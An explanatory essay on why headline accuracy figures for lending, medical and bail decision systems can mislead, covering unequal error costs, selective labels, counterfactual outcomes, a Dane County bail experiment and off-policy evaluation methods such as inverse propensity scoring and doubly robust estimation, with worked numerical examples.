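# What accuracy claims mean for decision systems when the environment changes

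## What an accuracy figure asserts

A decision system uses the recorded facts of a case to make or recommend a decision, usually by means of a statistical model with a cut-off. Lenders use these systems to approve loans, hospitals to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, and courts to advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. Buyers often judge them by accuracy, the share of predictions or decisions scored as correct on a stated set of cases. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences.

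A system is often less accurate for the buyer than the vendor's figure suggests. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to many public bodies buying systems that someone else developed for a different population, task or setting. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in hospitals. In an external test, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

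Such gaps do not require a mistake in anyone's arithmetic. A small invented case shows how they arise.

### The lender's 90%

A lender's system receives 1,000 applications in a year and approves 600. Of the 600 borrowers, 540 repay and 60 default. The vendor divides 540 by 600 and advertises the system as "90% accurate".

The division is right, but it leaves out the 400 declined applicants. Nobody knows which of them would have repaid, so the vendor cannot count these refusals as correct or mistaken. Accuracy over the whole pool could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the 400 would have repaid. The other 600 all borrowed in one year, at that year's interest rates and unemployment, and were approved under one particular rule. A looser rule would have approved others as well, and the share repaying would probably have changed, even with the same model.

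The 90% figure also does not show that the system was better than chance at picking applicants who would repay. If 90% of all 1,000 applicants would have repaid, a lottery that approved 600 of them at random would also have averaged 540 repayments.

A *prediction* is an estimate of something not yet known, here the probability that an applicant will repay. An *action* is the lender's decision to approve or decline. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps what the lender knows about a case to an action, such as "approve anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.8". The same model with two cut-offs gives two policies. A *loss* is a number for how badly an action turned out, given the outcome. Accuracy uses a loss of 0 when the decision matches the outcome and 1 when it doesn't, and equals one minus the average loss over the cases tested.

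*Policy value* is the average outcome that would result if a policy made the decisions in a stated environment:

V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]

Here X is what the lender knows about an applicant, π(X) is the action that policy π takes, Y(a) is the outcome that would follow from action a, and E is the average over applicants. Accuracy is a count over records, while value is a claim about what would happen, so comparing two policies may require both Y(approve) and Y(decline) for the same person. Liu and colleagues stress that nobody observes both. The missing one is a *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened had the lender acted differently. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows two readings of a declined applicant's outcome: either it exists but the lender cannot see it, or it exists only if the applicant is accepted. The second reading seems more natural for a loan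 that nobody made, and it implies that a better database would not recover the missing outcome.

### Equal accuracy, unequal value

Suppose another lender approved all 1,000 applicants for a trial month and so learned every outcome: 800 repaid and 200 defaulted. Each repaid loan earned 1,000 dollars, and each default cost 4,000 dollars. Three vendors run their systems on these 1,000 applications.

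| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Repayers declined | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Profit per applicant (dollars) | 640 | 460 | 680 |

System A earns 720,000 dollars from the 720 repayers it approves and loses 80,000 on 20 defaulters. System B earns 780,000 and loses 320,000. The two have the same accuracy, but A earns 180 dollars more per applicant. System C is the least accurate of the three but the most profitable. This ranking by profit depends on how much each repayment earns and each default loses. If a default cost only 500 dollars, for example because the loan was secured on a car, B would come first with 740 dollars per applicant, ahead of A with 710 and C with 680.

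Flores and colleagues give the exact relation. Let one kind of error cost c and the other 1 − c, and let R, the regret, be the average cost per case compared with perfect decisions. Then

accuracy = 1 − 2R, with c = 1/2.

So accuracy measures value in the special case where both errors cost the same. The trial lender's cost ratio is four to one, which makes c equal to 0.8. At that c, the regret is 0.032 for System A and 0.068 for System B. If the predicted probabilities are calibrated (of the applicants given an 80% chance, about 80% repay), the best cut-off is c itself, so this lender should approve at 0.8 and above. A system tuned for accuracy would approve at 0.5 and above. It would therefore accept an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, on whom the lender expects to lose 1,000 dollars.

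*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats each common measure as an implicit belief about how bad each kind of error is likely to be, and finds that accuracy corresponds to certainty that false positives and false negatives are equally bad. That belief is hard to defend in lending and harder in medicine. In prostate cancer screening, the example in Flores and colleagues, accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer, which can kill, and a false alarm, which can lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

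A vendor may fairly reply that it does not know its buyers' costs. In that case, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. It equals twice the regret averaged evenly over every c from 0 to 1, when the user sets the cut-off at c. They also derive a version restricted to a plausible range of costs. This seems good advice, but it addresses only how errors are weighted. They assume that the share of positive cases stays the same between testing and use, and a Brier score computed on the 600 approved borrowers would still leave out the other 400 applicants.

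### Why a held-out test normally works

Developers guard against inflated accuracy figures by setting some cases aside, building the system without them, and then scoring it on them. The reasoning behind this held-out test assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution of cases and outcomes, that nobody used them to build or choose the system, and that the cases the system will handle in use are drawn from the same distribution.

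Given the first two conditions, a short theorem does the rest. In the form stated by *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), with m test cases and probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

With 600 test cases and 95% confidence, the added term is 5.5 percentage points, so if the measured error is 10%, we can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 15.5%. With 10,000 cases, the term falls to 1.4 points. The theorem holds for any model, even one its developers understand poorly, which largely explains why the method is so popular.

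"True error" here means error on the distribution that supplied the test cases. Only the last part of the assumption makes it a forecast. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) therefore argues that a held-out test lets us infer future error but does not measure it. Adding cases from the wrong distribution does not help; a million approved borrowers, for example, would yield a very precise figure for approved borrowers only.

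The condition on prior use of the test cases is also easy to violate. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a vendor that tries many models on one test set and keeps the best will underestimate that model's error, sometimes substantially. Even if the lender's vendor avoided this, the accuracy figure can still mislead the lender about next year's applicants in three ways.

Past decisions determined which outcomes could be recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant. In credit, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing on the people selected by past decisions as if they were the whole population can be highly misleading, particularly when comparing fairness.

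Nickel proves a much broader limit for data that testers simply collect as a social system produces it. A few people or items supply most of these records. If the testers assume little about the rest, no estimate computed from the records can be valid for most of the system, even with corrections from causal inference. Nickel illustrated this by fitting 100 different models to MovieLens, a standard film-ratings dataset. All of them matched the observed ratings almost perfectly, but for the missing ratings, the median difference between two models' predictions was 23% to 49% of the full rating scale, depending on the pair.

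The proof gives equal probability to every world that fits the data and a limit on complexity. A lender can often do better, since it may have good reason to think that declined applicants resemble approved ones with similar incomes and debts. That reason has to come from outside the test, though, because the test contains no declined applicants.

**Outside change.** A *regime* is the set of conditions that determine which cases arrive and how actions lead to outcomes. Last year's loan applicants are representative of next year's only while the regime holds. The applicants may change, or the link between their circumstances and repayment may change. *Bridging the gap*, a survey of automated decisions in government by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, mentions slow drift in labour markets and the sudden break of the COVID-19 pandemic.

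Using a decision system can change the environment it was tested in. Loan applicants who learn what raises their score can raise it without becoming more likely to repay. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the same adaptation among people trying to evade fraud detection. They also describe a feedback loop in predictive policing. When a model rates a neighbourhood as high-risk, more police go there and make more arrests, whatever the true crime rate, and those arrests enter the data for the next model. In such cases, using the system can make the test result unreliable, even if the test was sound when the developers ran it.

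### What a complete claim specifies

Each of these gaps corresponds to something that the words "90% accurate" leave out.

| A complete claim states | In the lender's case |
|---|---|
| Policy | The model version, the cut-off, and whether staff may overrule it |
| Comparator | What would decide instead: loan officers, the old scorecard, a lottery |
| Population | All 1,000 applicants, or the 600 approved |
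| Period | When they applied, and how long the lender followed repayment |
| Environment | Loan terms, unemployment, and whether applicants know the rule |
| Scoring rule | Matches and mismatches, or dollars with each error at its own cost |

The *comparator*, the alternative policy against which a buyer judges the system, is the easiest item for vendors to omit. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is usually to apply eligibility categories and staff discretion. The comparison should also include a simple formula. Liu and colleagues cite the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used data from a large study of children and their families to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades. Complex models did about as well as simple benchmarks built on a few well-chosen variables.

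A complete claim for the lender might read: "For everyone who applied between January and June, under the loan terms and unemployment of those months, approving at a cut-off of 0.8 earned 70 dollars more per applicant than our loan officers' decisions would have." This difference between two policy values is much harder to establish than a ratio of two counts, because it depends partly on loans that one policy would have made and the other would not.

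### Sound decisions and bad luck

Even a complete accuracy claim is about averages, so it does not settle whether any single decision was good. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man with disabling chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The physician goes ahead with it and the man dies. The decision was sound given the facts available beforehand. Even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to those who survive surgery, patients who have the operation live 13.8 more years on average (92% of 15), compared with 10 without it.

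The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, on a scale from −3 to 3. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect, which appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

An accuracy score grades decisions by their outcomes. If a lender approves an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying and the applicant then defaults, the approval counts as an error even though it was a sound decision. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) makes this point about insurance, where a claim can look routine on all the available evidence and still become expensive, and a mishandled claim can settle without trouble.

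Over many cases, much of this luck cancels out. If each of 600 loans has an independent 90% chance of repayment, the number repaid will fall between about 525 and 555 in 19 years out of 20, so luck alone moves the reported accuracy by about two and a half points either way. This calculation depends heavily on the loans being independent. A recession affects all 600 borrowers at once, so one bad year may be closer to a single piece of bad luck than to hundreds.

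*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes scoring how closely a decision-maker's choices follow its own beliefs and preferences, on a scale from random choice to always taking the option with the highest expected utility. This score doesn't require correct answers to compare against, and luck in the outcomes doesn't affect it. However, it can't detect that a lender's probabilities are wrong if the lender acts on them with perfect consistency. Detecting that error requires outcomes, and Baron and Hershey themselves acknowledge that a run of similar decisions can teach the decision-maker about the odds.

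It is hard to know when an outcome carries that kind of lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which increasingly write notes to themselves after each task and read them before the next. In 256 synthetic tasks, a scripted agent chose the more reliable of two tools, and the tool failed by chance. A language model then wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh session of the same model read it alongside the full reliability record. The fresh sessions picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the note was irrelevant. Results varied widely among the 11 models tested, and five showed little or no effect.

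Most of the effect came from tasks whose record included no statement that failures were independent. Nakayashiki points out that switching tools in those tasks is not clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could be a sign of a current fault. A lender who sees a new default faces the same uncertainty. The default is one of the 60 expected if last year's conditions still hold, but it may be an early sign of many more if a recession has begun.

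## Accuracy when the outcomes of other choices are never seen

Y(a) is the outcome that would follow from action a. Statisticians call it a *potential outcome*. For a patient, Y(1) would be the outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. As with the lender's applicants, nobody ever observes both for the same patient.

A buyer who hears that a system "makes the right decision 95% of the time" will probably assume that, in 95% of cases, it picks the action that would have turned out best. Checking this directly would require knowing how each patient would fare under both possible actions.

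### Why a larger sample does not help

Imagine an enormous trial that assigns a treatment at random. Of the treated patients, 60% survive, compared with 50% of the untreated. Two very different populations could produce this result:

| Share of patients | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50% | 10% |
| Survive only if treated | 10% | 50% |
| Survive only if untreated | 0% | 40% |
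| Die either way | 40% | 0% |
| **Accuracy of treating everyone** | 100% | 60% |
| **Accuracy of treating nobody** | 90% | 50% |

Either action counts as correct here for a patient whose survival doesn't depend on the treatment. The trial shows how many people survive under each action, but not whether the same people would survive under both, so it can't distinguish the two populations. Treating everyone could be anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate, and adding patients to the trial would not narrow that range.

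The trial does settle how the two policies compare. Treating everyone is 10 points more accurate than treating nobody in both populations, and 10 points is also the difference in survival. The reason is a simple identity, which holds whenever the outcome is either good (1) or bad (0):

best-action accuracy of π = V(π) + 1 − E[max Y(a)]

V(π) is the policy value, here the share of patients who survive under policy π. E[max Y(a)] is the share whom at least one action would save. Nobody knows that share, but it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's accuracy from another's.

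Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a general version. They call a loss additive if it is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome, plus a term that may combine several potential outcomes but doesn't depend on the action. The difference in average loss between any two policies is *identified*, meaning that unlimited data would determine it, if and only if the loss is additive. The proof assumes that the recorded facts include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every action had some chance of being taken in every kind of case (*overlap*). A randomised trial satisfies both conditions.

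Some reasonable ways of scoring decisions are not additive. A physician who takes "do no harm" seriously may count killing a patient who would have lived as twice as bad as failing to save one who would have died. By that standard, treating everyone is the better policy in Population 1 and the worse one in Population 2, and the trial can't show which population is the real one. Counting how often a policy picks the best action also stops being additive when outcomes vary by degree, such as years of survival. A trial can then show which policy gives longer average survival, but not which one picks the better action more often.

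### The lender's range

Loans are simpler in one respect. A lender knows it earns nothing by declining an applicant, so the only missing outcome is whether each declined applicant would have repaid.

The earlier range of 54% to 94% reflects the unknown outcomes of the 400 declined applicants. The lender's 540 repaid loans were correct decisions, as was declining anyone who would have defaulted. Accuracy is therefore 540/1,000 if none of the declined applicants would have defaulted, and 940/1,000 if all of them would have. These are *worst-case bounds*, which assume nothing about the missing outcomes. They are 40 points apart because the lender declined 40% of applicants, and the gap would be the same with a million applicants if the lender declined the same share.

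Three kinds of extra information can narrow the range, each at a price.

Suppose the lender approves 50 of the 400 at random and 20 of them default. This suggests that about 160 of the 400 would have defaulted if all had been approved, so accuracy is about 70%, or between 65% and 75% after allowing for chance. As before, the lender earns 1,000 dollars on each repaid loan and loses 4,000 on each default, so this test costs it 50,000 dollars.

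**Differing leniency.** Suppose the lender sends another 1,000 applicants, picked at random from the same pool, to a lenient loan officer, who approves 800, of whom 680 repay. Depending on how many of the 200 declined applicants would have repaid, between 680 and 880 of every 1,000 applicants would repay and between 120 and 320 would default. The system approved 60 defaulters, so it must have declined between 60 and 260 defaulters, which puts its accuracy between 60% and 80%. At the same figures, the lenient officer earns the lender about 100,000 dollars less than the usual system would. The method also works only if the officer affects repayment solely through the decision to approve or decline.

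**Limits on unobserved factors.** The lender might assume that declined applicants would default at one to four times the 10% rate of approved applicants. That gives 40 to 160 defaults among the declined and an accuracy of 58% to 70%. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes formal versions of such limits, including a cap on how far unrecorded information could have shifted the odds of approval. Making these assumptions costs the lender nothing, but its records can't confirm them.

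Declined applicants can be much riskier than approved ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted in the normal way. Selection probably does not explain the whole gap. Monedo normally accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047, so even if every rejected applicant had fallen that far behind, the overall rate would have been only about 58%. The random sample must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in when people applied.

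For lenders that don't approve some applicants at random, Kozodoi and colleagues propose drawing the missing outcomes at random, using the default probabilities that an earlier scoring model gave the rejected applicants. The lender repeats the draw many times and averages the results. Their experiments suggest that using this method to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%. The method depends on the old scores being roughly right about rejected applicants, although in their simulations it usually helped even when the scores were imperfect.

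### When the labelled cases mislead

Researchers use the term *selective labels* when past decisions leave gaps in the recorded outcomes, as the lender's did. Medical researchers have long called the same problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased when only some patients get the definitive test for the disease.

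Selective labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 300 of the lender's 400 declined applicants would have defaulted, and compare a rule that approves everyone with a cautious new scorecard:

| Correct decisions | Approve everyone | Cautious scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 600 approved earlier | 540 (90%) | 528 (88%) |
| Among the 400 declined earlier | 100 (25%) | 332 (83%) |
| Among all 1,000 | 640 (64%) | 860 (86%) |

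The lender's records contain only the first row, in which approving everyone looks slightly better. The old system had already removed most of the bad risks from the labelled cases, so spotting bad risks does little to raise a new system's measured accuracy on those cases.

The lender can correct this from its records if it based its decisions only on recorded facts and approved at least some applicants of every kind. It can then estimate how declined applicants would have behaved from how approved applicants with the same recorded facts did behave. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results under these conditions, but only ranges when the decision-maker saw information that isn't in the records.

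In this second situation, called *unobserved confounding*, something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject applicants with a court judgment against them, even when the scorecard would approve them. If the scorecard's data omit court judgments, a declined applicant may look identical to an approved one but be far less likely to repay.

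In some settings neither random trials nor comparable cases are available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of neurological recovery when treatment decisions prevent some patients' recovery from being observed. It scores forecasts for those patients against experts' guesses about what would have happened, and uses the usual measures for everyone else. This seems better than leaving those patients out, but the score then partly measures agreement with experts.

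### An experiment with bail decisions

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrestee's first hearing, the judge either grants a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula based on age and nine facts about criminal history, produces a recommendation. For each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers randomly decided, with even odds, whether to show the judge the recommendation. The design assumes that the recommendation could affect the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

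They classified each decision by what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond:

| On a signature bond, the arrestee | Judge grants signature bond | Judge demands cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| would not commit a new crime | True negative | False positive |
| would commit a new crime | False negative | True positive |

The court can wait to see what people released on a signature bond do, but it never learns what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The judge's error rate is therefore unknown, with or without the advice.

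With randomisation, researchers can still measure the difference between the two groups' error rates. Chance aside, both groups have the same share of arrestees who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. That share is the sum of true negatives and false positives, so if the advice raises true negatives by 2 percentage points, it must lower false positives by 2 points, but nobody can tell whether they fell from 12% to 10% or from 20% to 18%. Researchers can count false negatives directly in each group, so they can add the changes in false positives and false negatives to get the change in total errors.

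Total errors, false positives and false negatives did not change significantly when the judge received advice from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The judge did not simply ignore the advice. According to the counts in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026), the judge's decisions matched the PSA in 70% of cases without the advice and 76% with it. Yet the share of arrestees given cash bail was almost the same, at 25.2% without the advice and 25.6% with it. The advice seems to have changed who received cash bail more than how many did, without making the decisions noticeably better.

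The PSA did not decide any group of cases alone, but the researchers knew what it recommended in every case. When it agreed with the judge, both made the same errors. When it recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the researchers could see the outcome. They used worst-case bounds for the remaining cases, in which the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail. These made up 9% of the cases in which the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation and 7% of those in which the judge did.

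Even so, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA performs worse than the judge, but this depends on how much each error matters. Across all arrestees, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after release. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

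The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It too produced substantially more false positives than the judge. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The judge may also have had more information than Llama 3, such as a police affidavit or a defence lawyer's account of the arrestee's ties to the community.

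These results come from interim data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues present as an illustration of the method. The scoring also ignores what happens under cash bail. If an arrestee would commit a crime on either kind of release, demanding cash bail counts as correct even though it doesn't prevent the crime. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this by counting each crime or missed court date that actually happens as a loss, and bail or detention as a separate loss.

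### Comparing two policies without an experiment

The PSA comparison was informative largely because the PSA and the judge usually agreed. Guerdan and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary records, where nothing was randomised and past decision-makers may have used unrecorded information.

Suppose the lender considers a new system that would decline 50 of the 600 earlier borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted, and approve 40 of the 400 applicants the old system declined. The new system's accuracy lies between 55% and 95%, and the old one's between 54% and 94%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests the new system could be anywhere from 39 points worse to 41 points better.

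Most of that uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison, because it concerns 360 applicants whom both systems decline, so both are right or wrong about them together. Among the earlier borrowers, the new system corrects 30 of the old system's decisions but gets 20 wrong that the old one got right, a gain of 10. Among the 40 newly approved applicants, it could gain up to 40 correct decisions or lose up to 40. Overall, the new system is between 3 percentage points worse and 5 better. It is more accurate if fewer than 25 of those 40 people would default, which the lender could find out by lending to them.

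Guerdan and colleagues tried their method on a synthetic copy of about 48,000 patient records from a programme for high-risk patients. They compared the existing policy, in which physicians used an algorithm's risk score, with the algorithm alone. They measured negative predictive value, the share of patients left out who did not need the programme. Separate ranges for the two policies were conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over. Comparing the policies directly showed that the algorithm alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65. This result depends on an assumed limit on unrecorded factors. The method also offers no improvement for positive predictive value, which concerns only the people a policy selects.

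### Predictions for a treatment policy not in force

The same gap affects predictions meant to inform a treatment decision. American guidelines recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, for certain patients whose risk of cardiovascular disease without statins exceeds 7.5%. But in any long study, some patients start taking statins partway through. A model that accurately predicts what happened to them may understate the risk they would have faced untreated.

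Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Assessing model performance for counterfactual predictions*, therefore measure a model's error under a hypothetical policy, such as withholding treatment from everyone:

ψ(0) = E[(Y(0) − prediction)²]

They estimate it from the untreated patients, giving more weight to those who resemble the treated. This requires three assumptions:

- The outcome recorded for an untreated patient is the one that would follow if the policy withheld treatment.
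- Among patients with the same recorded facts, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare without it.
- Patients of every kind have some chance of going untreated.

Boyer and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one designed to predict untreated outcomes, using a simulation in which about half the patients received a treatment. On the observed outcomes, the ordinary model had the lower average squared error (2.9 against 5.5). When treatment was withheld from everyone, it had the higher error (3.6 against 1.0), so a developer who used the standard test on observed outcomes would have chosen the model that was worse at predicting untreated outcomes.

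The reversal was weaker in real data. Among 4,149 participants in an American heart study, the ordinary model had the lower error on observed outcomes (0.069 against 0.072). For a population without statins, the researchers' most robust method estimated a lower error for the specialised model (0.087 against 0.090), but the difference is small relative to the standard errors of 0.005 and 0.006. Their three methods also gave noticeably different estimates, which they take as a sign that at least one of the underlying statistical models was wrong.

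Testing a model this way can require more information than running it. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) discusses a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where social workers decide which calls to investigate based partly on the allegations they hear. A prediction tool can't process the allegations during the call, but the agency records them, so researchers can use them later to correct for confounding when they estimate the tool's error.

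### Is counterfactual accuracy an empirical quantity?

The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected to this way of reasoning. He called a table that lists both Y(0) and Y(1) for each person a "metaphysical array", because nobody can observe both. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) adds that treating potential outcomes as real makes sense only if the present state of the universe fully determines its future. On this view, an untreated patient may have no definite outcome under treatment for a system to predict correctly or incorrectly. Dawid does accept questions about what would happen if a physician treated the next patient, which he calls "hypothetical forecasting" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

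*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accepts half of the objection. Data can't refute any claim about how the same person's outcomes with and without treatment are related, such as the claim that the treatment kills 40% of patients who would otherwise have lived. But data can refute claims about each outcome separately. If someone says that 70% of patients would survive with treatment, a trial can treat a random sample and find that only 60% do. Random assignment makes the treated group representative, so this test doesn't require anyone to have both outcomes.

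*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces the continuing philosophical dispute to whether adding enough unobserved variables can always turn a probabilistic account of causes into a deterministic one, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl holds and Dawid denies. Evaluators can mostly avoid taking sides by using Koch and Imai's additive losses, which compare policies using only facts about each potential outcome separately, as Dawid's approach allows. A randomised trial can test the claim that a system saves three more patients per hundred than doctors do. If the claim is that the system picks the best treatment for 95% of patients, the trial will usually give only a range for that percentage.

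## Estimating a new policy's value from past decisions

Randomised trials are slow and expensive, and some policies are too risky to try on anyone. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) explain that engineers at the music service Spotify can often test hundreds of ideas a week on old records, but only a few on live users. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from records of decisions made by another, called the *logging policy*.

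Suppose a clinic has two treatments, A and B, and has been choosing between them at random, giving A to 90% of patients and B to 10%. A new policy would reverse these shares. The clinic has 1,000 records:

| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The old policy succeeded with 520 patients, or 52%. The clinic wants to know how the new one would have done.

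### Reweighting the records

The records contain more A patients and fewer B patients than the new policy would produce. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) corrects the mix by weighting each record. The weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the logging policy took it. Each A record gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and each B record gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. The 450 successes with A then count as 50, and the 70 successes with B count as 630. The total is 680 out of 1,000, so the estimated value is 0.68.

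In symbols, with n records,

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Here xᵢ, aᵢ and yᵢ are the known facts, the action and the outcome in record i. The new policy takes action a with probability π(a|x) in a case with facts x, and the logging policy does so with probability μ(a|x). Over many cases with the same facts, the weighted outcomes average

Σₐ μ(a|x) × [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] × E[Y(a)|x] = Σₐ π(a|x) E[Y(a)|x].

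The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the average outcome under the new policy.

The price is precision. The 100 B records carry 90% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on them. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) ≈ 123.

This is roughly how many patients the clinic would need in a live test of the new policy to get an equally precise answer. The test's margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 3 percentage points with 1,000 patients and about 8 with 123.

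The plain IPS formula has an even wider margin, 14 points, because its result also depends on how many patients happened to get B. If chance had given B to 110 patients instead of 100, with the same success rates, the formula would return 0.74. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n fixes this and returns 0.68. This *normalised* version is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as records accumulate.

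### Adding a model of outcomes

The *direct method* uses a model instead of weights. An evaluator fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action, then averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. The simplest model for the clinic is the two observed success rates, which give 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68 again.

This estimate is usually steadier than IPS because it doesn't use large weights, but any error in the model carries over into it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) points out that developers typically fit the model without regard to the new policy, so it may be least accurate on the actions that matter most. Suppose the clinic's model was trained mainly on A patients and predicts 50% success for both treatments. The direct method would then return 0.50 and make the new policy look worse than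 the old one.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(yᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

With the faulty model, the first part is 0.50. The model correctly predicted 450 successes among A patients, but it predicted 50 among B patients and there were 70. The 20 extra successes, each with a weight of 9, add 180/1,000 = 0.18, which brings the estimate back to 0.68.

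The estimator can also survive wrong weights. If the evaluator uses μ̂ in place of the true logging probability μ, the average error is

Σₐ π(a|x) × (error of r̂ for action a) × (1 − μ(a|x)/μ̂(a|x)).

Each term multiplies the model's error by an error in the probabilities, so it vanishes if either is zero. This is why the estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true value as records accumulate, when either ingredient is right. Suppose the clinic's evaluator wrongly believes that the old policy gave B to 20% of patients:

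| Doubly robust estimate | Logging probability of B correct (10%) | Logging probability of B wrong (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct (B succeeds 70%) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Model wrong (B succeeds 50%) | 0.68 | 0.59 |

With the wrong probability, plain IPS would return 0.37.

A model reduces noise only to the extent that outcomes are predictable. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) notes that people click on roughly one display advert in a thousand. Even an excellent model can predict little about which displays will get clicks, so for adverts the doubly robust estimate is almost as noisy as IPS.

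### Four assumptions

These estimates require **overlap**, meaning that in every kind of case, the logging policy sometimes takes each action the new policy would take. Suppose the clinic had given A to all 1,000 patients and 500 recovered. The new policy's value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, because nobody knows how patients would have done on B. The IPS formula gives 0.05 because it in effect treats every missing B patient as a failure. The normalised version gives 0.50, which is just A's success rate. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.1 instead of about 1.

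*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods across the sciences, distinguishes thin overlap from missing overlap. More records eventually help when overlap is thin, but when it is missing, the evaluator can only report a range, however many records there are. Assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes can narrow the range.

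**Known action probabilities.** A website that randomises its choices can save the probability of each one. Doctors and loan officers don't write down the probabilities of their decisions, so evaluators have to estimate them from the records. Small errors matter most for rare actions. Mistaking 10% for 20% halves the weight of every B record, while mistaking 90% for 80% raises the weight of an A record by only an eighth.

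**No unobserved confounding.** Suppose the clinic's doctors chose the treatments and tended to give B to stronger patients, but did not record who was strong. Strong patients recover 80% of the time and weak ones 40%, whichever treatment they get. If 75 of the 100 B patients were strong, but only 225 of the 900 A patients, the records would match the clinic's table. The new policy would succeed with 52% of patients, the same as the old one, yet IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator would all estimate 68%. The doubly robust estimator fails too because its outcome model and its treatment probabilities both leave out patients' strength.

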